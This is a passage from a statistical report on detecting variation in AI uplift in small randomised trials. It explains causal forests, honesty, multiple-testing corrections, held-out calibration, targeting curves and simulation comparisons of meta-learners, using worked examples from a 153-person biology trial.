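Each leaf needs at least five people from each arm, so a group needs at least 10 per arm before it can be split. Suppose the 38 people used to choose the splits include 19 from each arm. A split down the middle leaves 9 or 10 per arm on each side, so a further split is barely possible. No tree can have more than three leaves, because four would need 20 people per arm and the smaller arm has at most 19. A single tree therefore has at most two splits, which is too few to show that AI helps novices who are also young, confident and good at writing prompts.

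The 38 people who estimate uplift also leave about 10 per arm in each of two leaves. If s is again the standard deviation of results among similar people, the standard errors are:

uplift in one leaf: s × √(1/9.5 + 1/9.5) = 0.46s

difference between two leaves: 4s/√38 = 0.65s

For cell culture, where s is 48.5 percentage points, these are 22 and 31 points. The average uplift was 13.5 points.

The choice of split is just as uncertain. Suppose the researchers recorded ten unrelated yes/no characteristics, each dividing participants equally, and none of them moderates uplift. The estimated difference in uplift has a standard error of 31 points for each characteristic, and the tree splits on the one with the largest difference. Half the time, that difference will be at least 58 points. Without honesty, it would become the tree's estimate, whereas an honest estimate would be zero on average, with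 a standard error of 31 points.

Now suppose that one of the ten really is a moderator, and that uplift differs by 44 points between its two halves, the smallest difference that a planned interaction test could reliably detect. On average, the first split would use that characteristic in about 35% of trees, compared with 10% if the choice were random. If the true difference were 13.5 points, as large as the average uplift, the share would be only about 13%.

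### From one tree to a forest

Wager and Athey combined causal trees into causal forests in a 2018 paper. As in any random forest, each tree uses a random sample of participants and considers a random selection of characteristics at each split. With ten characteristics, the default settings usually include most of them.

In the original version, every tree estimates uplift and the forest averages the estimates. Athey and colleagues instead use the trees to measure how similar each participant is to the person whose uplift is being estimated. For a person with characteristics x, the software finds the leaf where that person belongs in each tree. Every trial participant in that leaf gets a weight of one divided by the number of participants in it, and everyone else gets zero. The participant's final weight is the average over all trees. For example, if a participant shares a leaf with the person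 in two of three trees, and those leaves hold 20 and 10 participants, the weight is (1/20 + 1/10 + 0)/3 = 0.05. The weights of all participants sum to one. *Generalized Random Forests* compares the method to looking up a person's nearest neighbours, except that the trees use the data to define what counts as near.

The forest then compares the two arms among these weighted neighbours. Rehill (2024), in *How Do Applied Researchers Use the Causal Forest?*, gives the estimate as:

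tau(x) = sum of weight × (Y − m(x)) × (W − e(x)), divided by sum of weight × (W − e(x))²

Each participant's own characteristics go into m(x) and e(x). In an evenly split trial, this formula reduces to the weighted average of U, the same values that the R-learner uses. The forest is therefore an R-learner whose base learner is a set of neighbourhoods. It has no explicit penalty, but the minimum group size restrains it in a similar way, because large leaves average over many people. (The software also adjusts for any remaining imbalance between the arms among the neighbours, which can change the estimate slightly.)

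To get the residuals, grf first fits one random forest to the scores and another to the treatment. It predicts each participant's score and treatment using only trees that were fitted without them. In a randomised trial, researchers should set the propensity score to 0.5, since otherwise grf estimates a number they already know. *Comprehensive Causal Machine Learning* (2024) reports simulations in which these predictions left some bias that cross-fitting in separate groups removed. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that such cross-fitting fits their theory more exactly, but prefer grf's method because it is quicker.

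Centring matters most when characteristics predict who gets the treatment. In simulations of this case with 800 people and ten characteristics, Athey and colleagues found that centring roughly halved the squared error, from 1.92 to 0.91 in the units of their table. When treatment was random, the error was 0.85 without centring and 0.87 with it. However, characteristics in that simulation predicted the average outcome only through the treatment effect, so centring had little to remove. In AI trials, where earlier performance often predicts scores well, centring should reduce noise more.

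### What does averaging many trees repair?

A single tree depends heavily on which 76 people it uses and how it divides them. Another random draw could produce a different split and a different conclusion. Averaging 2,000 trees removes most of this instability, uses everyone's data and smooths the estimates. For example, one tree might estimate an uplift of 5 points for people under 30 and 20 points for everyone older, while a forest whose trees split at different ages would show uplift rising gradually with age.

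Averaging over trees cannot remove chance variation in the trial's data, because all the trees draw on the same 153 people. If several experienced participants in the control arm had a bad week, their low scores appear in hundreds of trees. The grf guide distinguishes this variation from the sample, which only more participants can reduce, from the variation between forests grown on the same data, which more trees reduce.

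Averaging also weakens real differences. If each tree makes only one split in the trial with a true difference of 44 points, the 35% of trees that split on the moderator show the full difference on average. The rest mix the two halves and show no difference between them. The forest's average estimate is therefore about 15 points. For a true difference of 13.5 points, it would be less than 2. When a forest estimates nearly the same uplift for everyone in a small trial, an analyst cannot tell whether uplift is nearly uniform or the trees rarely split on the moderator.

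Even much larger trials can be too noisy for a causal forest. Nie and Wager simulated a randomised study of 10,000 people and tried a causal forest, BART and a combination of the two. At the highest noise levels, none of them did much better than giving everybody the same estimate.

### What do the confidence intervals assume?

The grf package can also calculate a standard error for each estimate. It grows the trees in small sets, two trees per set by default, and each set uses a random half of the participants. If estimates vary more between sets than between trees within a set, they must depend on who is in the sample. The manual recommends growing more trees for confidence intervals than for estimates alone, and its examples use 4,000.

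The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on a theorem by Athey and colleagues. As the number of participants grows, the forest's estimate follows a bell curve centred on the true tau(x). The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Average outcomes and uplift change smoothly with people's characteristics, without sudden jumps.
- The characteristics vary continuously, and no combination of values is too rare. Yes/no questions do not strictly qualify.
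- The trees are honest, every split leaves a minimum share of people on each side, and every characteristic has some chance of being used at every split.
- Each tree uses more people as the trial grows, but a smaller and smaller share of the participants.

A trial with 153 people is far from the conditions of the theorem, as the last assumption shows. The share of people each tree uses must not fall too quickly as the trial grows, because a tree that uses too few people has leaves that cover people who are too different from one another. With ten characteristics, the formula in *Generalized Random Forests* lets the share fall no faster than N^(−1/11), even if every split divides people equally. At that rate, a trial would have to be about 2,000 times as large for the share to halve. By default, the software keeps the share at one half whatever the size of the trial.

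The more practical problem is bias. The theorem guarantees that the forest's systematic error becomes negligible next to its random error in a large enough sample, and the interval allows only for the random error. In the example above, the forest shrank a true difference of 44 points to about 15. The interval does not reflect this error, because the trees from every half-sample are equally shallow and tend to understate the difference in the same way, so it could be narrow and still miss the true value.

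Each interval also applies to one set of characteristics chosen in advance. If an analyst picks the person with the highest of 153 estimates, that person's interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time, even if all the assumptions hold.

### Which characteristics matter?

A forest of 2,000 trees is too large to read. *Variable importance for causal forests* (2023) notes that the forest's estimate is not an average of the trees' own estimates, so looking at individual trees can mislead. Researchers therefore often report variable importance, a score for how much the forest relied on each characteristic. Rehill, who reviewed 133 published applications of causal forests, lists it among the usual ways of presenting results. The version in grf counts how often the trees split on a characteristic and gives more weight to splits near the top.

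This measure favours characteristics with many values. A yes/no question, such as whether someone has used a chatbot before, offers one possible split. A characteristic with three equally common values offers two, and a reasoning score might offer twenty. Each extra split is another chance to find a large difference by luck. If neither the yes/no question nor the three-valued characteristic moderates uplift, a tree grown on a large enough sample would still split on the three-valued one about 65% of the time, whereas an unbiased rule would choose each half the time. The advantage grows with the number of values. Honesty does not help, because importance depends only on the half of the data used to choose the splits.

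One remedy is to shuffle a characteristic's values among the participants, regrow the forest and measure the shuffled version's importance. The shuffled version has just as many values but no connection with uplift. If the real version scores no higher than a typical shuffled one, its importance is not evidence that it is a moderator.

When the outcome is success or failure, a causal forest's splits also depend on whether it measures effects as differences or ratios. Shirvaikar, Storås and colleagues (2023), in *Targeting relative risk heterogeneity with causal forests*, warn that a forest built on differences can highlight characteristics that mainly predict the outcome. For example, if AI multiplies everyone's success rate by 1.5, the trees will often split on experience, because experts start from a higher rate and so gain more percentage points. Shirvaikar and colleagues modified grf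 so that it can split on ratios instead.

Analysts also use importance to decide which characteristics to include in a forest. An example in the grf manual first grows a forest to predict outcomes, drops the characteristics with low importance, and fits the causal forest to the rest. This can discard a moderator. Suppose AI raises native speakers' scores from 55 to 65 and lowers other participants' scores from 65 to 55. Both groups average 60 over the two arms, so language would look useless for predicting scores, even though it determines whether AI helps or harms.

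## How can a real difference in uplift be told from chance?

Researchers who search for the people who gain most from AI will find some, even if everyone gains the same. Suppose AI raises success at cell culture by exactly 13.5 points for everyone in the biology trial, and researchers divide the 153 participants into eight equal groups by age, sex and experience. Each group has about 19 people, so we calculate that its estimated uplift has a standard error of 2 × 48.5/√19, or about 22 points. The largest of eight independent estimates is, on average, 1.42 standard errors above their mean, or more than 31 points here. The best-looking group would therefore show an uplift of about 45 points, and the worst-looking group a loss of about 18.

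Picking a group because its estimated uplift is high makes that estimate too high on average. If researchers name one group in advance, its estimate is right on average. Testing every group for significance does not remove the error, because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. With ten independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

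### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every P-value by the number of tests. It is strict, and we calculate that a trial with ten tests needs about 70% more participants to keep the same power.

*HTE I* recommends the Romano-Wolf correction instead. It simulates the whole set of estimates many times with no true differences and compares the real results with the largest simulated ones. It loses less power because it accounts for overlap between the tests. In the survey on government spending, one of seven comparisons between political groups had a P-value of 0.078 after the Bonferroni correction and 0.036 after Romano-Wolf. A third option, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It suits exploratory work, where a few false findings are tolerable.

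Hong and colleagues tested whether each of three characteristics moderated uplift, and their smallest P-value was 0.12. If none of them did and the tests were independent, about a third of trials would still produce at least one P-value that low.

A correction works only if researchers count every test they ran, including those they dropped. Pre-registration fixes the list before anyone sees the results. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, found that 76 of 189 randomised trials in leading economics journals reported effects for at least one subgroup. They advise researchers to name in advance any characteristic they consider important, because a search has less power than a planned test. But they think looking only at planned subgroups wastes information. In their example, a trial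 of ways to encourage childhood vaccination in Indian villages, the plan listed broad kinds of characteristics because the researchers had no theory about which ones mattered.

Some searches have no obvious number of tests. Craig, Redelmeier and Tibshirani (2020), in *Finding and assessing treatment effect sweet spots in clinical trial data*, look for the range of illness severity in which a treatment helps most. They pair treated and untreated patients of similar severity, order the pairs from mildest to most severe, and try every possible range. Then they repeatedly shuffle the pairs' results and run the search again after each shuffle. The P-value is the share of shuffles in which the best range looks at least as good as the best range in the original data.

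In a malaria trial with 5,488 children, the newer drug cut deaths by 12 percentage points within the range where it appeared to help most, and did not cut them outside it. Only one of 1,000 random shuffles of the data produced a stronger result. An AI trial could search in the same way for the range of skill where people benefit most, since complete beginners may be unable to follow a chatbot's advice and experts may not need it. But the trial would have to be fairly large. In simulations with 400 patients, every method Craig and colleagues compared had difficulty when the range covered only about 10% of patients.

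### Testing predictions on other people

The more general remedy is to choose the groups using some participants and measure uplift in others. Honesty does this inside each causal tree. A held-out sample does it for a finished model of any kind:

1. Randomly set aside some of the participants, for instance a third.
2. Fit a model of uplift to the rest, using an X-learner, a causal forest or anything else.
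3. Use the model to predict an uplift, S(x), for each person set aside.
4. Compare these predictions with the actual results of the held-out people in the two arms.

Chernozhukov and colleagues argue that researchers should test predictions on held-out data instead of trusting a method's theoretical guarantees. With many characteristics, no method can estimate tau(x) reliably unless its true form is fairly simple, which nobody can check. Measuring the average uplift of a held-out group requires few assumptions beyond those needed to measure the average uplift of a whole trial. Wager (2024), in *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity*, agrees and adds that the approach gives researchers the right incentives, because those with a good model will often detect differences in uplift, while those with a poor one will be unable to say anything about who gains most.

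A model can also rank groups usefully when its individual predictions are far from accurate. If three groups have true uplifts of 5, 6 and 7 points and a model predicts 30, 60 and 90, its predictions are all much too high, but they put the groups in the right order.

A histogram of everyone's predicted uplift can't show whether uplift really differs between people, because a wide spread may be noise. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated a treatment with no effect on anybody, trained a random forest on 500 people, and found that its predictions still varied from person to person. The spread may also be narrow only because the sample is small, as the previous section explained.

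### The calibration test

The calibration test measures how closely true uplift follows predicted uplift. Chernozhukov and colleagues call it the best linear predictor, because it finds the straight line that best predicts tau(x) from S(x):

best prediction of tau(x) = β1 + β2 × (S(x) − average S)

β1 is the average uplift, and β2 is the covariance of tau(x) and S(x) divided by the variance of S(x). If β2 is 1, predicted differences in uplift are the right size on average. If it is 0.5, the real differences are half as large as predicted. It is 0 if uplift does not vary or if the predictions have no linear relation to it.

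Although nobody can observe tau(x), the held-out participants' scores are enough to estimate both numbers with a regression:

Y = controls + β1 × (W − e) + β2 × (W − e) × (S(x) − average S) + error

Here e is the propensity score, and the controls are predictions from people's characteristics, included to reduce noise. In an evenly split trial, β2 is the slope of a line that predicts U (the value in the previous section) from S(x).

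In the invented twelve-person trial, the X-learner predicted uplifts of 11, 13 and 15 at the three skill levels, although everyone's true uplift was 12. Suppose the researchers test twelve new people, again with two from each arm at each level:

| Skill level | Predicted uplift | Mean of U among new people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 14 |
| 2 | 13 | 9 |
| 3 | 15 | 13 |

The slope is [(−2 × 2) + (0 × −3) + (2 × 1)]/8 = −0.25. This gives no sign that the predictions work, but with only twelve people the standard error is about 2.3, so the data are also compatible with a β2 of 1.

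The vaccination trial gave a much clearer result. Chernozhukov and colleagues compared 25 villages that received a package of small incentives, text reminders and local ambassadors with 78 that did not. β2 was 1.05 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.26) when they made the predictions with a penalised linear regression, and 0.90 (0.69 to 1.11) with a neural network.

A β2 clearly above zero shows that uplift varies with the measured characteristics and that the model has captured some of that variation, but not how much. A model that captures only one of five moderators can still have a β2 of 1 if it estimates that moderator's effect correctly.

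### Average uplift in sorted groups

Sorted group effects are easier to explain to people outside statistics. Researchers sort the held-out participants by predicted uplift, divide them into equal groups, and subtract the mean outcome without AI from the mean outcome with AI in each group. If the ranking is informative, measured uplift should tend to rise from the bottom group to the top. The main test is whether measured uplift differs between the top and bottom groups.

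In the vaccination trial, the package added about 2.8 measles vaccinations per village per month on average. It added 13.2 in the fifth of villages with the highest predicted effect and reduced vaccinations by 8.0 in the lowest fifth. The difference between these two groups was 21.6, with an interval from 13.7 to 29.7.

That interval is probably too narrow. Chernozhukov and colleagues held out a third of the data each time. If they kept each village's months together, a held-out sample had about 34 villages, and each fifth of it had about seven. Only one or two of those seven received the package. The usual formulas for standard errors are unreliable with so few treated villages.

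Small AI trials have the same difficulty. If the biology trial held out 51 people, each fifth would have about ten, and the difference between the top and bottom fifths would have a standard error of about 43 points. Splitting them into halves would be more sensible. *HTE I* notes that with too few people, the group effects often go up and down instead of rising steadily.

To learn who is at the top of the ranking, Chernozhukov and colleagues compare the average characteristics of the top and bottom groups, a step they call classification analysis. In the villages where the package worked best, 13% of older children had received the measles vaccine by 15 months of age, compared with 24% where it worked worst. Gains were larger where earlier vaccination was lower, though low vaccination may be a proxy for some other feature of those villages.

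Wager points out that this comparison describes a ranking but does not validate it. The model builds the ranking from people's characteristics, so the top and bottom groups will differ in those characteristics even if the ranking is worthless. In the twelve-person example, everyone in the predicted top group is at skill level 3 and everyone in the predicted bottom group is at level 1, yet both groups gain 12 points. Researchers should make the comparison only after the ranking has passed one of the other checks.

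### The targeting curve

Sorted groups require a decision about where to cut the list. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, avoid this by considering every possible cut. For each share q of participants, their targeting curve, or TOC, shows how much more the top-ranked people gain than everyone does on average:

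TOC(q) = average uplift among the top share q − average uplift among everyone

The curve always ends at zero, because the top 100% is everyone. The area under it, the AUTOC, summarises the ranking in one number. If the ranking is unrelated to uplift, the true area is zero, so an area significantly above zero on held-out data is evidence that people ranked higher tend to gain more.

To estimate the curve in an evenly split trial, researchers can sort the held-out people by S(x), average U over the first person, the first two, the first three and so on, and subtract the overall average from each result. Each difference is the height of one point on the curve, and the average height is the estimated area. The table shows a coarse version with four points for two invented trials, each with an average uplift of 10.

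| Quarter, by predicted uplift | Uplift, trial A | Curve, trial A | Uplift, trial B | Curve, trial B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 20 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Second | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Third | 10 | 3.3 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Average height (AUTOC) | | 4.6 | | 5.4 |

The AUTOC is larger in trial B, where a few people gain a lot. A related measure, the Qini coefficient, multiplies each height by q before averaging, which gives both ends of the ranking equal weight. The Qini coefficient is 1.9 in both trials. For misuse, where a few people with large gains may matter most, the AUTOC seems the better choice.

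The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use it to test any ranking, including one made without a model of uplift. An AI trial could rank people by pre-trial test score, lowest first, and check whether that order predicts who gains. *HTE I* notes that in small samples a simple rule may work better than noisy estimates of tau(x). If researchers choose the rule before the trial, they need no training data and can use every participant's data to test it.

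Large trials do not always produce a useful ranking. Yadlowsky and colleagues found no significant evidence of varying effects in two well-known trials of blood pressure treatment, but they found such evidence for some advertising campaigns in a large marketing trial.

### What does it cost to split a small sample?

Using more participants to test a model leaves fewer to train it. The table shows our calculations for the difference in cell culture uplift between the top and bottom halves of a ranking in the biology trial.

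| People who test the ranking | People who train the model | Standard error | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 102 | 27 points | 76 points |
| 76 | 77 | 22 points | 62 points |
| 153 (halves named in advance) | None | 16 points | 44 points |

The first two rows are optimistic because they give the difference between the halves the model picks out. A model trained on 102 people will put many participants in the wrong half, which makes that difference smaller than the difference between the correct halves.

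Even in the Argentine trial, we calculate that a test on a held-out third of the 1,174 participants would have detected the difference in uplift between the two education groups only about half the time, assuming a model that separated the groups perfectly. In simulations reported in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022), a causal forest needed 400 people for training and 2,000 for testing to detect varying effects reliably.

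The result also depends on which people are randomly held out. If two analysts of the biology trial each held out a random third, their estimates of the difference between the halves would typically be about 31 points apart, even if their models ranked everybody identically. An analyst who tried several splits and reported the best one would again be picking the best-looking result.

### Why not test everybody?

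Cross-fitting seems to help because it uses every participant to test a ranking. Researchers split the participants into, say, five groups and rank the people in each group using a model trained on the other four. They then combine the five results.

The five results are not independent. Suppose there are only two halves, A and B, and one characteristic, skill, which does not moderate uplift. If skilled people seem to gain more in A by chance, the model trained on A ranks them at the top in B. If they also seem to gain more in B, both models' rankings appear correct when tested on the other half. If they seem to gain less in B, both rankings appear wrong. The two results therefore never cancel out, as independent results often would, so extreme averages are too common.

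In *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests*, He and Yan (2026) prove that the calibration test gives false positives almost twice as often as it should in this case. Their result also contradicts Imai and Li's published theorem that the standardised estimates follow a bell curve. With many characteristics, the estimates come closer to a bell curve but still vary more than the usual test assumes. He and Yan propose joint calibration, which keeps the usual calculation but compares the result with simulations in which the same random noise is used both to choose the rankings and to test them.

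Wager proposes a sequential method that splits the trial data into parts. A model trained on the first part ranks the people in the second, a model trained on the first two ranks those in the third, and so on, so no part helps to rank an earlier one. He compared this method with two alternatives in 10,000 simulated trials of 1,000 people each, using causal forests and five parts.

| How the analyst combines the parts | False positives when everyone gains the same | Detections when uplift varies |
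|---|---|---|
| Treat them as independent | 9.7% | 83.4% |
| Take the median P-value | 0.2% | 21.1% |
| Sequential method | 5.2% | 65.5% |

The first method has a high detection rate, but it is invalid because it produces twice the allowed number of false positives. Of the two valid methods, the sequential one is far more powerful, but searching for a moderator still has less power than testing one named in advance. In the simulation with varying uplift, one of ten characteristics was a moderator, and uplift differed by half a standard deviation between its upper and lower halves. We calculate that researchers who had named that characteristic in advance would have detected the difference about 97% of the time.

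### Repeated splitting

The result from a single random split depends partly on chance, so Chernozhukov and colleagues split the data many times. In the vaccination trial, they drew 250 random splits, each with a third of the data held out, and repeated the whole analysis on every one. They reported the median estimate, the median P-value and the medians of the lower and upper ends of the confidence intervals. This makes two analysts with the same data much less likely to disagree.

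Strictly, under the weakest assumptions, the median P-value has to be doubled. Chernozhukov and colleagues advise against doubling because their simulations suggest that the median is already conservative, which is consistent with the 0.2% in Wager's table. They also recommend reporting how much the estimates vary between splits.

The two approaches can be combined. *Comment on "Sequential validation of treatment heterogeneity"* (2025), a reply to Wager, repeated the sequential method over many splits of the same simulated trials. False positives fell sharply and power rose.

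Repeating the split removes the luck of any single split, but the result still depends on who happened to take part in the trial. Each split also produces a different model, so the "top fifth" is a somewhat different set of people each time. The median across splits describes how well such models typically rank people. An employer who wants to use one of these rankings to decide who gets AI training would have to test that ranking on new people.

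A registered plan should specify the moderators, the model, the share of people held out, the number of splits and groups, and the check that will count as the main result.

### What do researchers do in practice?

Rehill reviewed 133 applied causal forest studies, 54 of them experiments, and counted the methods researchers used to present their results. Many studies used more than one.

| Method | Studies |
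|---|---|
| Plot predicted effects against chosen characteristics | 58 |
| Report variable importance | 35 |
| Draw a histogram of predicted effects | 33 |
| Show effects in groups sorted by predicted effect | 26 |
| Regress corrected individual values, such as U, on characteristics | 12 |
| Use a targeting curve or something similar | 9 |

The three most common methods do not test whether the differences are real. Rehill warns that sorted groups also mislead unless researchers estimate the effects on held-out data. Without held-out data, the top group looks too good and the bottom group too bad. Only two studies formally tested whether the sorted groups differed.

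Causal forests predict each person's uplift from trees grown without that person, so Rehill considers a separate held-out sample redundant for the predictions themselves. But *HTE I* explains that ranking two people against each other requires a model that used neither person's data. Otherwise, someone in the AI arm who did unusually well by luck raises the predictions for similar people but not her own, and so ranks below them. Researchers can avoid this by dividing participants into parts and ranking people only within their own part, using a model trained on the other parts.

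A less common mistake, found in seven studies, was to treat the forest's predictions as observed results and fit an ordinary regression to them. The forest has already smoothed away much of the noise, so the regression's standard errors are probably too small.

Rehill is most concerned about small samples. A plot or an importance score without a confidence interval can suggest a pattern that is due only to chance, and researchers who then test that pattern on the same data have chosen their test to fit the chance result. He recommends running an overall test, either the calibration test or a targeting curve on held-out data, before searching for particular groups.

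In a trial the size of most AI studies, that first test will usually find no differences in uplift. *HTE I* lists three possible reasons: the sample was too small, the method missed the differences, or uplift barely varies with the measured characteristics. A sample of 153 participants could easily be too small, so a negative result is only weak evidence that uplift barely varies with those characteristics.

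## How well do these methods perform in small trials?

The true value of tau(x) is unknown in a real trial, so researchers test the methods on simulated trials, in which they set each person's effect themselves. *Comparing Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials* (Miratrix, Polskaia and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 methods on simulated trials that, like most AI trials, had random assignment and arms of equal size. Predicting the average effect for everybody was only modestly less accurate than the best method, and more accurate than many of the others. The smallest simulated trials had 1,000 participants, more than six times as many as the biology trial.

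### Eighteen methods and two education trials

Miratrix and colleagues started from two real US trials. Career Academies, a high school programme that includes work experience, had 1,764 participants. The Accelerated Study in Associate Programs, which gives community college students advice and financial help, had 2,397. They then built the simulated trials in four steps:

1. Generate 100,000 artificial people whose characteristics and outcomes resemble those in the real trial.
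2. Fit a method to the real trial and treat its predictions as the artificial people's true effects. Nine methods took turns at this, so that no single kind of method always had an advantage.
3. Rescale the effects so that their standard deviation is 0.2 standard deviations of the outcome, or 10 percentage points for a yes/no outcome.
4. Draw 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 people, give a random half of them the treatment, fit every method, and predict the effects for 10,000 other people.

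They repeated the last step 100 times in each setting. This amount of variation is plausible for an AI trial. In Argentina, the gap in uplift between the two education groups (0.408) would by itself give uplift a standard deviation of about 0.2.

The table shows some of the results. A rank correlation of 1 means a method put people in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the true one.

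| Method | Typical error, 1,000 people | Rank correlation, 1,000 people | More accurate than the average effect (share of all scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-learner with BART | 0.13 | 0.45 | 97% |
| Causal forest | 0.14 | 0.42 | 95% |
| R-learner with the lasso | 0.15 | 0.29 | 86% |
| Average effect for everyone | 0.16 | – | – |
| T-learner with the lasso | 0.16 | 0.35 | 76% |
| T-learner with random forests | 0.17 | 0.41 | 42% |
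| T-learner with BART | 0.21 | 0.41 | 28% |
| Linear regression with an interaction for every characteristic | 0.23 | 0.38 | 37% |
| The same, plus interactions between characteristics | 0.48 | 0.17 | 3% |

(The errors average over outcomes on different scales, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.)

The S-learner with BART came first, with an error about a fifth smaller than that of the average effect. Nine of the 17 methods that ran in every scenario had larger errors than the average effect at this sample size. These nine included the T-learner with BART and the regression that many researchers would try first, with an interaction term for every characteristic.

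The methods were better at ranking people by how much they gained from AI assistance than at predicting the size of each person's gain. The T-learner with BART produced predictions that were too spread out, and its errors were 50% larger than the causal forest's. But it put people in roughly the right order, almost as accurately as the causal forest did.

Miratrix and colleagues give an example with a correlation of about 0.5, in which 58% of the people in the true top fifth were also in the predicted top fifth, compared with 20% for a random ranking. The example may be better than average, because we calculate that a rank correlation of 0.45 would put only about 42% of the true top fifth in the predicted top fifth if true and predicted effects follow bell curves. Miratrix and colleagues think such rankings can help set broad priorities but are not precise enough for high-stakes decisions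 about individuals.

They did not simulate a trial as small as the biology trial, but the trend in their results gives a rough idea of how the methods would perform in one. Between 5,000 and 1,000 people, each halving of the sample raised the error of the S-learner with BART by about 16% and lowered its rank correlation by about 0.09. If the trend continued down to 153 people, the error would be about 0.20 and the correlation about 0.2. We calculate that predicting the average effect for everyone would then be about as accurate. The trend may not continue so smoothly, but we see no evidence in the results that the methods would do better.

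Miratrix and colleagues assumed that treatment has exactly the same effect on people with the same characteristics, so predictions for individuals would be even worse in a real trial.

Adding 12 or 21 irrelevant characteristics to the six that influenced the effects made the estimates worse. The rank correlation for the S-learner with BART fell from 0.59 to 0.50, averaged over all sample sizes. The error of the regression with an interaction for every characteristic rose by 54%. A small trial should therefore use a short list of characteristics that researchers have good reason to think influence the effects.

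Finally, Miratrix and colleagues applied the S-learner with BART to the real earnings of 1,254 Career Academies participants. Subtracting the control mean from the treatment mean gives a monthly gain of $230 for men and $73 for women. The S-learner's estimates average $203 and $115, so it shrank the gap from $157 to $88. Other methods that had done well in the simulations, including a causal forest, also found larger gains for men. The result therefore does not depend on one method, but it could still be due to chance, because every method used the same participants.

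### Why do researchers recommend different methods?

Studies disagree about which learner to use. Künzel and colleagues recommend the X-learner with BART for small datasets, Okasa advises against the S-learner, and Miratrix and colleagues found an S-learner best. The six earlier comparisons that Miratrix and colleagues list also disagree. In one of them, by Caron and colleagues (2022), T-learners beat S-, R- and X-learners when effects were complicated, but an X-learner was among the best methods when effects were simple.

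Much of the disagreement about the S-learner comes from its base learner. Okasa used random forests and gave them 100 characteristics, of which at most five mattered. Each split could use only a random ten of the 101 columns, so the treatment arm was available at about one split in ten. In Okasa's main simulation with 500 people, the S-learner had a typical error of 0.878. Making the arm available at every split cut this to 0.765, about the same as the T-learner's 0.766 and close to the X-learner's 0.743, which was the lowest.

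BART has this problem to a lesser degree because it repeatedly tries small changes to its trees, using any column, and mostly keeps those that improve the fit. The result from Miratrix and colleagues therefore supports the S-learner with BART, but not S-learners in general. They also tried an S-learner with the lasso, but dropped it because the lasso often removed every interaction, which made the estimated effect the same for everybody.

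The studies also simulated effects of different sizes. In Okasa's main simulation, effects ranged from −1 to 3, and random variation in outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. A method that pulls its estimates towards zero makes large errors when effects are that big. When Okasa set every effect to zero, the S-learner was the most accurate method at every sample size. Miratrix and colleagues simulated much smaller differences between people, which favour cautious methods.

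Okasa's simulations also differ from an AI trial because people's characteristics influenced who received the treatment. Some methods lost accuracy because they had to estimate the propensity score, which researchers know in a randomised trial.

Miratrix and colleagues never tested the X-learner properly, because the available software was too slow or failed to reach a solution in their pilot runs. Their results therefore do not conflict with the advice from Künzel and colleagues. In the simulations by Künzel and colleagues, the X-learner was never the worst of the three recipes, although the S-learner usually did better when the treatment had no effect. For an evenly split AI trial, the S-learner with BART seems the better default, since it has done well in realistic simulations of such trials. The case for the X-learner is stronger when one arm is much smaller than the other. Okasa recommends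 it when one arm has 15% or fewer of the participants, or about 25% if the sample is small.

Okasa's most realistic simulation gives reason for caution about all of these methods. It used data from a real education trial and added simulated effects between 0.098 and 0.278. With 500 people, the most accurate method, a cross-fitted X-learner, had a typical error of 0.103. Guessing the midpoint, 0.188, for every student would have produced errors of at most 0.09. An analyst would not know that midpoint and would have to estimate the average effect, but the comparison shows how little can be learned about small differences between people from a sample of 500.

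### Does honesty help in small samples?

Honesty means using different people to choose a tree's splits and to estimate its effects, which leaves fewer people for each task. There is little direct evidence on whether honesty is worthwhile in small trials, and most of it is unfavourable. Brantner, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Methods That Combine Multiple Randomized Trials*, cite simulations by Dandl and colleagues in which causal forests did better without honesty in settings designed to resemble a randomised trial. Brantner and colleagues add that honesty requires large samples, and they left it out of their own main simulations. Künzel and colleagues, however, chose honest forests because they perform well with noisy data and are better suited to calculating confidence intervals.

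The X-, R- and DR-learners all fit several models in sequence. Okasa compared fitting every model on the whole sample with using a separate third of the sample for each of three tasks. Okasa also tested cross-fitting, which rotates the thirds among the tasks and averages the results. Honest forests use a related kind of splitting, but Okasa did not use them, to avoid reducing the sample further. The table shows typical errors in the main simulation.

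| Recipe | 500 people, everybody used throughout | 500 people, separate thirds | 500 people, cross-fitting | 32,000 people, everybody used throughout | 32,000 people, cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-learner | 0.743 | 0.820 | 0.794 | 0.442 | 0.494 |
| R-learner | 0.815 | 0.932 | 0.825 | 0.529 | 0.554 |
| DR-learner | 0.817 | 1.053 | 0.880 | 0.463 | 0.409 |

With 500 people, using separate thirds of the sample gave the largest errors for all three recipes. Cross-fitting recovered some of the lost accuracy, but only the DR-learner with a very large sample did better with cross-fitting than without it. Even without cross-fitting, the forests had some protection against overfitting, because they predicted each person's score from trees grown without that person. In the simulation based on the education trial, though, cross-fitting helped even in a small sample, reducing the X-learner's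 error with 500 people from 0.112 to 0.103.

In the earlier example of ten yes/no characteristics in the biology trial, honesty makes trees less likely to split on a real moderator but keeps their estimates unbiased. If one characteristic moderates uplift by 44 points, about 35% of honest trees split on it, because each tree uses data from only 38 people to choose the split. Without honesty, each tree uses all 76 people in its sample, and we calculate that the share rises to about 55%. But if none of the ten characteristics is a moderator, half of the trees without honesty would estimate a difference of at least 41 points, whereas honest estimates would be zero on average.

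Turning honesty off may therefore make estimates more accurate when a strong moderator exists, but it makes false differences larger when none does. Researchers who turn it off have even more reason to test the result on other people.

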